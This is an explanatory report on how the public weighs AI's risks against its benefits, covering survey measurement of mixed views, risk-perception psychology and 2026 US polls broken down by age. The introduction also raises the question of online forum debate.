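# How the public weighs AI's dangers against its benefits, and how online forum debate affects those views

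## What the double-edged view of AI says, and how opinion about it is measured

The double-edged view of artificial intelligence (AI) is the belief that its potential harms and benefits are both very large, for example that AI may cure diseases but may also end in disaster. Both ideas are familiar to people without technical training. When 330 members of the US public wrote down their hopes and fears for *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), they mentioned better services, such as medicine, 74 times and AI becoming uncontrollable 49 times. In its review of earlier polling, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that AI researchers, in the largest survey of their field up to then, also gave non-negligible probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

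The double-edged view is about how much good and how much harm AI could do. People can hold it whatever they believe about how likely each is or which will outweigh the other, so someone who holds it may think a catastrophe improbable or be optimistic overall. This makes the view hard to detect with an overall verdict question, a poll question that makes people weigh good against bad in a single answer, such as whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI.

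Suppose a pollster could measure how much good and how much harm a person thinks AI could do, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Someone at 9 for both holds the double-edged view. Someone at 3 for both has a mild opinion, that AI will do some good and some bad. A third person has never thought about it and has no scores to give. All three could reasonably choose the middle answer, "about equally". But someone at 9 for good and 10 for harm, who also holds the double-edged view, will say "more concerned", and so will someone at 1 for good and 4 for harm who thinks AI is mostly a nuisance. Counting the people who choose the middle answer therefore includes some who don't hold the double-edged view and misses some who do.

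Psychologists faced this problem long before pollsters asked the public about AI. They usually measure an attitude on a single scale from negative to positive, with neutral in the middle. *The Gradual Threshold Model of Ambivalence* (Priester and Petty, 1996) uses the example of Hamlet, who longs for death and dreads it. Such a scale would record him as neutral or slightly positive about suicide and miss his conflict. Hamlet is ambivalent, meaning he holds strong positive and strong negative evaluations of the same thing at once, but an indifferent person, with weak reactions both ways, would get the same score. To tell the two apart, researchers either ask people whether their attitude is mixed, or measure their positive and negative reactions separately and combine them with a formula.

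The double-edged view is closely related to ambivalence, but it is a belief about AI's consequences, and someone could hold it without feeling torn. Few AI surveys are detailed enough to distinguish the two.

### What people mean by a middle answer

Many people choose a middle answer when asked to weigh AI's risks against its benefits. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew Research Center poll in which 37% of US adults did so. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of the polling literature, cites an Office for National Statistics survey in which 28% of British adults saw more risks than benefits, 14% saw more benefits, and 43% said the two were equal. People who answer "equal" may think both are large or both are small. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance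 of AI* interprets such answers as "ambivalence or a balanced view", though being torn about AI is different from judging its risks and benefits to be balanced.

*Middle alternatives revisited* reports an experiment on what people mean when they answer "neither/nor" to a survey question. In Britain in 2008, interviewers asked 3,113 people one of three questions, assigned at random, about the European Commission, nanotechnology, or whether the advantages of genetically modified foods outweigh any dangers. Anyone who answered "neither/nor" then had to say why. Only 16% of this group on the European Commission, 13% on nanotechnology and 25% on genetically modified foods said their opinion was right in the middle. Most had no opinion. People who claimed more interest in the subject were more likely to hide a "don't know" behind "neither/nor", which suggests that they were saving face. In a second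 round with 2,084 people, interviewers offered a random half an explicit "don't know" option, and the share choosing "neither/nor" did not change.

Swedish results give slightly more support for treating the midpoint as a real middle position. Lindgren, Lundmark and Martinsson (2019), in *Reasons for Choosing the Midpoint in Response Scales*, asked 9,056 members of an online panel about raising unemployment benefits and about increasing the number of wolves in Sweden, and asked those who chose the midpoint to explain why in their own words. On wolves, 27% of them gave only reasons that fit a real middle position, meaning ambivalence or satisfaction with the status quo. Adding a "don't know" option raised that to 35%. In a follow-up study with preliminary coding, 48% of those who chose the midpoint on wolves mentioned a lack of knowledge and 5% mentioned ambivalence.

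This probably doesn't carry over fully to AI. *Middle alternatives revisited* deliberately used obscure issues and warns that hidden "don't knows" should be rarer on familiar ones. AI is now familiar to most people in the US, where 95% of adults have heard at least a little about it, Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The wording also matters, because a person with no opinion can truthfully choose "neither agree nor disagree" but not "equally concerned and excited". In older experiments where the middle answer stated an actual position, few people used it to cover a "don't know".

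Still, many people have not made up their minds. Yam reported that when Pew asked US adults whether AI would harm or benefit them personally, 43% said harm, 24% said benefit, and a third were not sure. She likened that third to undecided voters. Even if every blank answer could be removed from the middle group, it would still combine the people at 9 and 9 with the people at 3 and 3. The British follow-up question would not have separated them either, because its only option for a real opinion was "right in the middle".

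### Asking about good and harm separately

Some surveys ask about AI's risks and benefits in separate questions, so that a respondent can rate both high. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of support for military AI, uses four questions on benefits and four on risks because people may see AI as highly beneficial and highly risky, as neither, or as mainly one of the two. Earlier work supports this approach. According to *Conditional Values* (2026), the psychologists Schepman and Rodway showed in 2020 that positive and negative attitudes to AI can coexist and that one is not simply the reverse of the other.

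A British survey shows how much the question format can matter. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77.3% of respondents agreed that they felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots, and 69.6% agreed that they felt worried about the potential risks. Those shares add up to 146.9%, so at least 46.9% of the sample must have agreed with both. Yet on a single slider from 0 (more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms), the average was 56.7, which looks like mild optimism.

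That 46.9% is not the share with the double-edged view, because most of those who agreed did so only "somewhat", and somebody who is somewhat enthusiastic and somewhat worried sounds more like the person at 3 and 3. Only 35.3% strongly agreed that they were enthusiastic, and 30.8% strongly agreed that they were worried. These two groups could have no members in common, or everyone who was strongly worried could also have been strongly enthusiastic, so the share with strong feelings both ways could be anywhere from zero to 30.8%. Only a count of the people who gave both strong answers can narrow that range. Finding the double-edged view requires separate questions about enthusiasm and worry, but a survey that publishes only the two totals can't show how many people hold it.

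### The vocabulary of disaster, and the wording of questions

The meaning of "disaster" also varies. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, for example by surviving under machines or rulers it can never remove. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. The term seems to have started on forums in 2009 and became widely known in 2023. Published figures run from 0%, from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, to 99.9% or more, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts his above 95%. Part of that spread is real disagreement, and part may come from people attaching different time limits or conditions to the number, or meaning different things by "doom". A p(doom) also covers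 only the danger side of the double-edged view, not the benefits. Someone at 10% may expect great benefits in the other 90% of cases, or very few.

The disaster scenarios usually involve superhuman AI, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human performance at nearly all intellectual tasks. Ordinary respondents can distinguish this from less capable AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, asked 2,000 US adults about "expert-level" and superhuman AI separately in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Respondents expected superhuman AI to arrive much later than expert-level AI, and few thought that expert-level AI would quickly lead to it. Most polls use only the word "AI", so they may count together the answers of one respondent who has a chatbot in mind and another who is thinking of a machine that outthinks everybody.

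Framing is the choice of wording, comparison or emphasis used to present an issue. Pew's concerned-or-excited question is a small example. In 2021, as Roser points out, Pew introduced it by describing "artificial intelligence computer programs" that learn to do things like recognise speech or pictures; later versions use only "artificial intelligence (AI)". Pew treats the results as one trend. The change of wording is unlikely to explain most of the large rise in concern over that period, but people who read an introduction about speech recognition are more likely to think of harmless uses.

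### Who gets asked

Even a well-worded question can give misleading results if the people who answer it don't represent the public. In a probability sample, pollsters recruit people at random from the population, so that everyone has a known, non-zero chance of selection, as Dreksler and colleagues define it. Anyone can join an opt-in panel, often through a banner ad or a social media post, and usually for small rewards. Pollsters can adjust an opt-in sample to match the population on traits such as age and sex, but they cannot adjust for whatever made a person sign up. Probability samples cost more and are rare in this field. In the database of AI opinion research that Dreksler and colleagues drew on, which covers 2014 to 2023, only 18% of the surveys with usable information used probability samples, and 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments.

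Opt-in polls can give very different results from polls of randomly chosen people. In a December 2023 opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth". Pew asked the same question in the same words on its own panel, which it recruits by mail from randomly chosen home addresses, and found 3%. According to Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024), the gap is probably due to "bogus respondents", who click through surveys quickly to collect the reward and may misstate their age to get past the screening questions. In an earlier opt-in test, 12% of respondents who claimed to be under 30 said they held a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Roser cites the Holocaust question to explain why he left opt-in polls out of his comparison of AI surveys.

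Respondents who answer at random inflate estimates of rare opinions the most. If a share *b* of a sample answers yes or no at random, and a share *p* of the rest hold some view, the poll will report (1 − *b*)*p* + *b*/2. With 10% answering at random, a view that 2% hold comes out at 6.8%, more than three times the true figure, while a view that half the population holds still comes out at 50%. So opt-in polls deserve the most suspicion on rare opinions, such as near-certainty that AI will kill everyone.

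That fits the objection to dismissing all opt-in polls in *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* (Sides, 2024). Opt-in polls were more accurate than probability polls in the 2020 US presidential election, and one bad result about young people and the Holocaust does not show that the method fails on every topic. Random recruitment also does not fix a badly worded question. Pew Research Center disliked the wording it had copied, partly because people who are unsure tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. The same tendency could have inflated the overlap between enthusiasm and worry in the British chatbot survey, because people who agreed with both statements out of habit would have been counted as both enthusiastic and worried.

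The polling is also mostly American, so its results may not hold in other countries. Dreksler and colleagues note that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in the United States or Britain.

### Online forums

Much of the public argument about AI takes place on online forums. Reddit, the best known of the large general ones, consists of many thousands of communities called subreddits, each with its own topic, rules and volunteer moderators. AI comes up in subreddits about technology or the future, and also in ones about work, art or school. LessWrong is a small, specialist forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning. Its members have argued about existential risk from AI since 2009.

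On both sites, someone posts a link, a question or an essay, and others reply to the post and to each other, so the discussion branches. Readers vote posts and comments up or down. By default, the software tends to put recent, well-liked posts near the top and well-liked comments ahead of others, and it can collapse comments that many people have voted down. LessWrong gives more weight to the votes of members whose own writing has earned many upvotes. It also has a separate agreement vote on comments, so readers can upvote a well-argued comment even if they reject its conclusion.

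The posts a visitor sees on a forum are far from a representative sample of public opinion, because people choose to join, only a minority of them write, and earlier readers' votes decide which posts stay visible. An opinion that gets voted down may be common among members but hardly appear on the page. This sorting could also affect members' own views. Group polarization is the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme in their view after discussing it, and it seems likely on a forum that rewards agreement. But a thread can also show a hopeful reader the best case for alarm, or an alarmed reader a good rebuttal, and either might come away expecting both more benefit and more harm from AI.

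How common is the double-edged view among people without technical training? And does debate on online forums move people toward it, away from it, or neither?

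## How people judge risk and benefit together

The number of people who see both large risks and large benefits in AI should depend partly on how people make these judgments. If both judgments come from one general feeling about AI, people who like it will see large benefits and small risks, people who dislike it will see the opposite, and hardly anyone will see both as large. If people instead start from how powerful AI seems, more of them may see both as large, because a powerful technology can do more good and more harm. Psychologists have studied such judgments since the 1970s, mostly about older technologies such as nuclear power and food preservatives.

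### Dread and unfamiliarity

Chauncey Starr proposed that economic data could reveal how much risk people accept in return for a benefit. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people directly instead. Their 76 participants came from the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, and judged 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. Some rated the risks and others the benefits. Everyone then rated the risks on nine characteristics, such as whether people take them on voluntarily and whether they kill one person at a time or many at once. In this psychometric approach, researchers measure perceived risk with rating scales, then look for the qualities that make one hazard feel worse than another.

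The nine characteristics largely reduce to two factors, or groups of ratings that rise and fall together. One is dread, which is high when a danger horrifies people and could cause a fatal catastrophe. The other is unfamiliarity, usually called "unknown risk", which is high when a danger is new, has delayed effects, and is poorly understood by both scientists and the people who face it. Later work, including Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), used much the same pair and counted lack of control as part of dread. In *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. They found the two factors again, and their participants ranked the 30 items by risk in much the same order as people had in the 1970s.

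AI was on neither list, but a superhuman AI that escaped human control would probably score near the top for dread, since it could kill everyone and no individual could avoid it by being careful. It would also be unfamiliar, because nobody has encountered one. The closest item on the list is probably nuclear power, which people in 2013 rated 5.97 out of 7 for catastrophic potential and 5.28 for dread. A chatbot that helps with homework would get very different ratings, so it makes sense to apply the approach to one kind of AI at a time, as *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) did with 71 scenarios in Germany. AI will become more familiar with time, but people may not dread it less. Between the two American studies, people came to see the 30 items as less new and better understood, while the average dread rating barely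 changed, from 2.85 to 2.84.

People can dread a technology and still find it useful. Fox-Glassman and Weber had people give the least risky (or least beneficial) of 30 items a 10 and score the others in proportion, so that a 20 meant twice the risk (or benefit). Nuclear power averaged 64 for risk, second only to handguns, and 58 for benefit, which ranked ninth. Surgery got 45 for risk and 75 for benefit, smoking 56 and 13, and food colouring 17 and 17. Across all 30 items, average risk and average benefit were not significantly correlated. The 1978 participants' ratings had shown the same pattern. *How safe is safe enough?* reports "little systematic relationship" between risk and benefit, although later papers sometimes cite it as evidence that people see risky things as less beneficial.

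These averages can't show that any one person saw nuclear power as both very risky and very beneficial. In each study, one group rated the risks and another rated the benefits, so the high benefit score could have come mostly from nuclear power's supporters and the high risk score mostly from its opponents.

### One feeling, two judgments

When the same people rate both risk and benefit, however, a different pattern usually appears. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found that people tend to see high-risk activities and technologies as low in benefit, and high-benefit ones as low in risk. This inverse relationship is odd because risk and benefit probably rise together in reality. Very useful technologies may be safe or dangerous, but governments tend to ban those that are dangerous and nearly useless. Alhakami and Slovic linked the pattern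 to people's overall evaluation of each technology. People who liked a technology judged its risks to be low and its benefits high, and those who disliked it did the reverse.

The pattern has exceptions. In *Characterising the Perceived Risks and Benefits of Some Health Issues* (1984), 159 people judged 15 health-related items, and the direction of the relationship between perceived risk and benefit depended on the item.

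One explanation for the inverse relationship is the affect heuristic, in which people judge both risk and benefit from one overall good or bad feeling about a thing. Asked about the risks or the benefits of nuclear power, they consult the same feeling, which is quicker than weighing evidence. A less emotional explanation would also fit the data. People might roughly subtract one from the other, reporting the risk that remains after allowing for the benefits, and the benefit that remains after allowing for the risks. Fox-Glassman and Weber, who copied the 1978 instructions closely, told their participants not to do this and to judge only "gross" risks or benefits, which may be one reason they found no inverse relationship.

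Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tried to distinguish between the two explanations by making people hurry. Hurrying should weaken the inverse relationship if subtraction causes it, since subtraction takes thought, but strengthen it if the cause is a quick feeling. Fifty-four first-year psychology students in Western Australia rated 23 items for risk and for benefit on seven-point scales. Twenty-eight of them had 5.2 seconds per rating, with an on-screen countdown and a beep when time ran out, and the other 26 had no time limit.

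The inverse relationship was stronger under time pressure. Finucane and colleagues calculated each student's correlation between risk and benefit ratings across the items, leaving out cigarettes and solar power, which had the most extreme ratings. (Correlations range from −1, a perfect inverse relationship, to +1, a perfect positive one.) The correlation averaged −0.45 for the hurried students and −0.33 for the others, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

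For opinion about AI, it is more useful to look at one technology at a time and check whether the people who see more risk in it also see less benefit. The average correlation over the 23 items was −0.37 in the hurried group but only −0.12 in the unhurried one. For nuclear power, the figures were −0.30 and −0.07. The groups were small, so the results for single items are unreliable, and for mobile phones the relationship was slightly stronger without time pressure. Still, students who had time to think and who rated a technology as riskier rated it only slightly less beneficial, on average. Finucane and colleagues suspect that Alhakami and Slovic's participants, who rated items quickly as part of a longer experiment, also felt some time pressure. People who click through an online survey probably do too, in which case the survey would understate how many of them would see a technology as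 both risky and beneficial if they stopped to think.

### Telling people about only one side

The second experiment tested the affect heuristic more directly. If people infer both risk and benefit from one feeling, then good news about a technology's safety should make it seem more beneficial, even if the news contains nothing about benefits. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short passage about each technology and rated it again. One group read only that the risks were high, another that the risks were low, a third that the benefits were high, and a fourth that the benefits were low. The low-risk passage on nuclear power described the industry's good safety record and its federal inspectors. After students read it, their average rating of the risk fell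 from 7.48 to 6.61, and their average rating of the benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

The averages mostly moved as the affect heuristic predicts, but individuals were much less consistent. The passages moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction in only half of 657 cases. Within that half, the other rating moved the opposite way 45% of the time, as predicted. It didn't change 31% of the time, and 23% of the time it moved the same way, so that people saw more of both risk and benefit, or less of both. A single feeling can't easily explain that last group, although some of it must be noise from people who didn't remember their earlier answers exactly.

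In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated this experiment with the original passages and far more people, 776 in the United States and 776 in Britain. The table shows how much people who had read only about risks changed their rating of benefits, and vice versa, again on a ten-point scale.

| What people read | Rating of the other side | Prediction of the affect heuristic | Average change |
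|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | Falls | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | Rises | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | Falls | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | Rises | −0.14 |

Three of the four results match the prediction. In the fourth, people accepted that the benefits were low but did not conclude that the risks were high. The Oregon students had not drawn that conclusion about nuclear power or food preservatives either. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news of low benefits may stir little feeling, or that people know useless technologies are seldom very dangerous. The other studies they review also had mixed results. King and Slovic got similar results with new consumer products in 2014, and Skagerlund and colleagues found the inverse relationship for many other hazards in 2020, but Raue and colleagues failed to find it in 2019.

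The experiment shows that information about either risk or benefit changes judgments of the other, but Efendic and colleagues point out that it doesn't show that feelings cause the change. Some people may read "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". Others may reason that if a power station is likely to have accidents, the cost of cleaning up makes it less useful.

Public argument about AI also differs from these passages in that people usually hear about both risks and benefits. The British half of the study had a fifth group, of 192 people, who read about both together. Efendic and colleagues reasonably left this group out of the analysis, because they could not test whether information about one changed ratings of the other when the passage covered both. The experiments therefore show how people respond to only a warning or only an advertisement, but provide very little evidence about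 how they respond to reading that AI may cure cancer and may also kill everyone.

### Putting a number on ambivalence

In 1995 Thompson, Zanna and Griffin published one of the best-known formulas for turning separate positive and negative ratings into a single ambivalence score. With P for the strength of a person's positive evaluation and N for the strength of the negative one, it is

A = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

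The first part of the formula is the average strength of the two evaluations. The second part is the gap between them, and a larger gap lowers the score. *Ambivalence versus Valence* (2009) describes most such formulas as the sum of the intensity and similarity of the two evaluations.

The formula subtracts the gap between a person's two ratings from their average. Someone with ratings of 5 and 5 gets a score of 5, since there is no gap. Ratings of 5 and 2 have an average of 3.5 and a gap of 3, which gives 0.5. Ratings of 3 and 3 give 3. The formula therefore separates strong mixed feelings from weak ones, and gives a low score to anyone whose feelings are mostly on one side.

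If S is the stronger evaluation and W the weaker, the formula becomes A = (3W − S)/2. (Riketta (2000), in *Discriminative Validation of Numerical Indices of Attitude Ambivalence*, gives it as 3W − S, which is twice this value.) Adding a point to the weaker side raises the score by 1.5, but adding a point to the stronger side lowers it by 0.5. On a scale from 0 to 10, someone at 10 for harm and 6 for good scores 4, and so does someone at 4 and 4. Equal scores make sense for ambivalence, since the first person leans clearly one way, but they make less sense for the double-edged view, because the first person thinks AI could do enormous harm and a good deal of good, while the second expects little of either. A better way to find people who hold the double-edged view is to use the weaker rating alone and count everyone who has a high one. Riketta lists the weaker rating as an ambivalence index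 in its own right, from work by Kaplan in 1972.

The formula is also only a rough guide to whether people feel torn. Riketta had 100 German students read four traits of an imaginary fellow student, of which zero to four were bad. The students rated how positive and how negative they felt about the person, and how mixed their feelings were. Scores on the formula were highest for the person with two good traits and two bad, as they should be. The scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the students' own reports of mixed feelings, the highest for any of the six formulas Riketta compared. That leaves more than half of the variation in those reports unexplained. In three earlier studies, the correlations for the various formulas ranged from 0.21 to 0.52.

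Schepman and Rodway made the same separation for AI in the questionnaire behind their 2020 findings. Their General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale scores positive and negative attitudes separately. According to *Conditional Values*, they later found that positive attitudes were associated with general trust and negative attitudes with distrust of corporations. This is some evidence against a single feeling behind both, since a single feeling should have roughly the same causes whether the questions measure its positive or negative side.

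Shum and Lau (2024) then used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people by their whole pattern of answers, and identified three groups: enthusiasts, sceptics and the indecisive. *Conditional Values* points out that groups built from answers about AI are bound to differ in their attitudes to AI, so finding enthusiasts and sceptics is unsurprising. The indecisive group is more interesting, but its label is as ambiguous as a middle answer in a poll.

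### Power and liking

The rival to the affect heuristic is the idea that people who think a technology is powerful think it can do both more good and more harm. This would explain why surgery and nuclear power scored fairly high for both risk and benefit in Fox-Glassman and Weber's study, while food colouring scored low for both. The evidence for it is indirect, because none of the experiments on the affect heuristic measured how powerful people thought a technology was. Both explanations could apply to the same person.

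A small model shows how they would combine. It is an illustration and not a finding. Give each person two numbers: power, for how much difference they think AI can make, and liking, for how they feel about it, with 0 as neutral and negative numbers for dislike. Then suppose that

risk = power − liking

benefit = power + liking

Someone who rates AI's power at 8 and likes it slightly (a 1) will rate its risk at 7 and its benefit at 9. If they liked it just as much but rated its power at 3, they would rate its risk at 2 and its benefit at 4.

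Suppose also that power and liking are independent, so that knowing how powerful a person thinks AI is gives no clue to whether they like it. The covariance of risk and benefit is positive if people who give higher ratings for one tend to give higher ratings for the other, and negative if they tend to give lower ones. Here it works out as

Cov(risk, benefit) = Cov(power − liking, power + liking) = Var(power) − Var(liking)

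where Var, the variance, measures how much people differ from one another.

If the correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit is negative, people differ more in how they feel about AI than in how powerful they think it is, and those who see more risk tend to see less benefit. If it is positive, they differ more about AI's power, and those who see more risk tend to see more benefit too. If it is zero, the two kinds of disagreement are equally large and cancel out, even though people's feelings about AI and their views of its power both affect their answers.

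Dividing the covariance by Var(power) + Var(liking) gives the correlation. If the variance is 4 for power and 1 for liking, the correlation is 3/5, or 0.6, and if the two are swapped it is −0.6. The Australian students' average correlation of −0.12 without time pressure would mean that the variance of their liking was about 1.3 times that of their sense of power, and the −0.37 under time pressure would mean it was about 2.2 times. In real surveys, careless answers also pull the correlation towards zero, and people who give high numbers to every question push it upwards, which could be mistaken for a shared belief in AI's power.

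The sign of the correlation also doesn't show how many people hold the double-edged view. If everyone put AI's power at 8 and liking ran from −1 to 1, risk and benefit would have a perfect inverse relationship, yet everyone would rate both at 7 or higher and so hold the double-edged view. If people had no feelings about AI and their estimates of its power ran from 1 to 4, risk and benefit would rise together perfectly, but nobody would hold that view. So even firm proof of the affect heuristic for AI wouldn't show that the double-edged view is rare.

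In the model, the lower of a person's two ratings equals how powerful they think AI is minus how strongly they like or dislike it. To hold the double-edged view, people must think AI is very powerful and not like or dislike it so strongly that one rating drops. The benefit rating minus the risk rating equals twice their liking, because power adds equally to both ratings and cancels out. A question asking for an overall verdict would therefore measure how people feel about AI but not how powerful they think it is.

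In the model, an argument might also change someone's mind in two separate ways, by changing how much they like AI or how powerful they think it is. News that an AI company lied about its safety tests would probably make people like AI less, so they would see more risk and less benefit. News that AI had designed a new virus from scratch might make them like it less too, but it would also make AI seem more powerful. If the second effect were larger, they would expect both more harm and more good.

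## Polls that ask for one overall verdict on AI

In 2026, five US polls with probability samples asked people to weigh AI's good against its bad in a single answer. Roser compared the polls and found more negative answers than positive ones in all five. The gap varied widely, with almost six negative answers for each positive one in one poll and about four for every three in another.

### Five American polls

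Since 2021, Pew has asked people how they feel about AI's growing role in daily life: more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. In its survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 37% felt both equally and 9% were more excited (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

Gallup and Bentley University surveyed 3,270 adults online from 4 to 11 May, asking whether AI does more harm or more good. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% thought AI does more harm than good, 9% thought the opposite, and 52% thought it does equal amounts of each.

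The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked adults what impact AI would have on the United States over the next ten years. The five possible answers ranged from "very positive" to "very negative", with "equal" in the middle. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports results from two waves. Between 17 February and 20 March, 42% of 1,330 adults expected a negative impact, 32% chose "equal" and 17% expected a positive impact. Between 16 June and 19 July, the figures for 1,320 adults were 39%, 35% and 18%.

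The other two polls had no middle answer. On 19–23 March, Quinnipiac University phoned 1,397 adults and asked whether AI will do more harm than good, or more good than harm, in their day-to-day lives. Of these, 55% said more harm, 34% said more good and 11% gave no opinion (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Quinnipiac asked again in September for a follow-up with the same title, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and got almost the same result, with 53% saying more harm, 34% saying more good and 13% giving no opinion.

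In a poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post* on 9–13 October, Ipsos asked 2,545 adults whether AI is good or bad for society. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57% said bad and 42% said good. Strong feelings were mostly negative, with 17% calling AI "extremely" bad and 2% "extremely" good.

The table puts the five polls in order of how lopsided they are, using the later Annenberg wave and the March figures from Quinnipiac.

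| Question | Negative | Middle | Positive | Negative answers per positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned or excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% | 5.8 |
| More harm or more good, with "equal" offered | 39% | 52% | 9% | 4.3 |
| Negative or positive for the US over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% | 2.2 |
| More harm or more good in daily life | 55% | not offered | 34% | 1.6 |
| Bad or good for society | 57% | not offered | 42% | 1.4 |

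### With and without a middle answer

Roser points out that fewer people report a positive view when a poll offers a middle answer. The table also suggests that people in the middle, on the whole, lean towards good when they have to choose. Gallup and Quinnipiac asked about harm and good less than two months apart. If the two questions were otherwise equivalent, removing the "equal" option would have added 16 points to harm and 25 to good, and left 11% with no opinion. Comparing Gallup with Ipsos gives a similar result, with 18 points going to the negative side and 33 to the positive.

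The questions were not equivalent, because Gallup asked about AI's current effects on society, while Quinnipiac asked by phone about its future effects on people's own lives. A proper test would offer the middle answer to a random half of one sample. But if the pattern is real, Pew's ratio of almost six to one makes Americans look more hostile to AI than they are, because it leaves out hopeful people who also have worries and so choose "equally".

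The wording of the middle answer probably matters too. In December 2025, RMG Research asked 1,000 registered voters whether AI programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for America. 41% said good, 40% said bad and 14% chose "neither good nor bad" (Napolitan News Service, 2025), far fewer than the 52% who told Gallup that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. Someone who expects AI to do little good or harm could choose either middle answer, but someone who expects a lot of both could hardly choose "neither". Many people in Gallup's middle group therefore probably see at least some of each. This comparison is weak evidence because naming ChatGPT in the RMG question may also have changed what people had in mind.

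A few polls of voters found more favourable views of AI than the five in the table. *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reports that HarrisX interviewed 2,011 registered voters in July 2026, and 56% had a favourable view of AI while 36% had an unfavourable one. In April, however, 54% of voters in a Fox News (2026) poll had an unfavourable view. Quinnipiac's figures barely moved between March and September, so opinion is unlikely to have swung that far in three months. The gap is more likely due to differences in the samples or in what people heard just before the question.

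Answers also depend on which effects people are asked to judge. In Quinnipiac University Poll's March survey, 64% expected more harm than good in education and 27% more good than harm, but on health care people split 45% to 43%. The Ipsos respondents were very negative about AI's effect on society but split almost evenly over its effect on themselves, with 50% saying good and 49% bad. Annenberg asked about 13 areas across its two waves. For medical research, 57% expected a positive impact and 16% a negative one, compared with 6% and 69% for personal privacy and data security. People giving a single verdict on AI have to combine their expectations about these different effects, and two people with identical expectations could reach different verdicts because one was thinking of cancer drugs and the other of data theft.

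Even so, people don't seem to make up their verdicts on the spot. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both waves, and their answers about AI's impact on the country had a correlation of 0.64, far higher than random answers would give. The verdict also held steady while opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% over those four months. The share expecting AI to be bad for the country fell by 2.4 points, which is within the margin of error.

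### Who has become more negative

Pew's series is the longest. The first three columns of figures cover all US adults, and the rest give the share of each age group that was more concerned than excited.

| Year | More concerned | Equally | More excited | Concerned, 18–29 | Concerned, 30–49 | Concerned, 50–64 | Concerned, 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
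| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Nearly all of the overall rise came between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT was becoming widely known. Since then the total has hardly changed, but only because different age groups moved in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. (These are not quite the same people each time, since somebody who was 28 in 2023 had left the youngest group by 2026.)

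Other polls show that opinion has worsened more recently. On Gallup's question, the share who saw more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. On Quinnipiac's question, that share rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share who expected more good fell by 4 points and the share with no opinion fell by 7, so some of the new pessimists may have been undecided before. Pew's results may not reflect these changes because its question asks about feelings, and a person can stay concerned about AI whether or not they think it has done much harm so far.

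Young adults are more negative about AI than older adults in most of these polls. Gallup found that 47% of people aged 18 to 29 thought AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. In the October Ipsos poll, 65% of those under 30 said AI is bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. In *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, McClain (2026) also found that young adults were the most likely to think AI will be bad for society and for them personally. Yet in Pew's concerned-or-excited series, people over 65 are still slightly more concerned than people under 30. Perhaps older people are uneasy about having more AI in their daily lives but don't expect it to do society much damage.

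Jobs are the most obvious reason for young people's pessimism. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, according to McClain and Park. But that only brought them level with people aged 30 to 64, so this expectation can't fully explain why the young are now more negative than people in middle age. Losing an entry-level job, or never getting one, may be more serious at 22 than at 55. Distrust of businesses could also contribute. Gallup found that 41% of people aged 18 to 29 did not trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly, up from 29% a year before.

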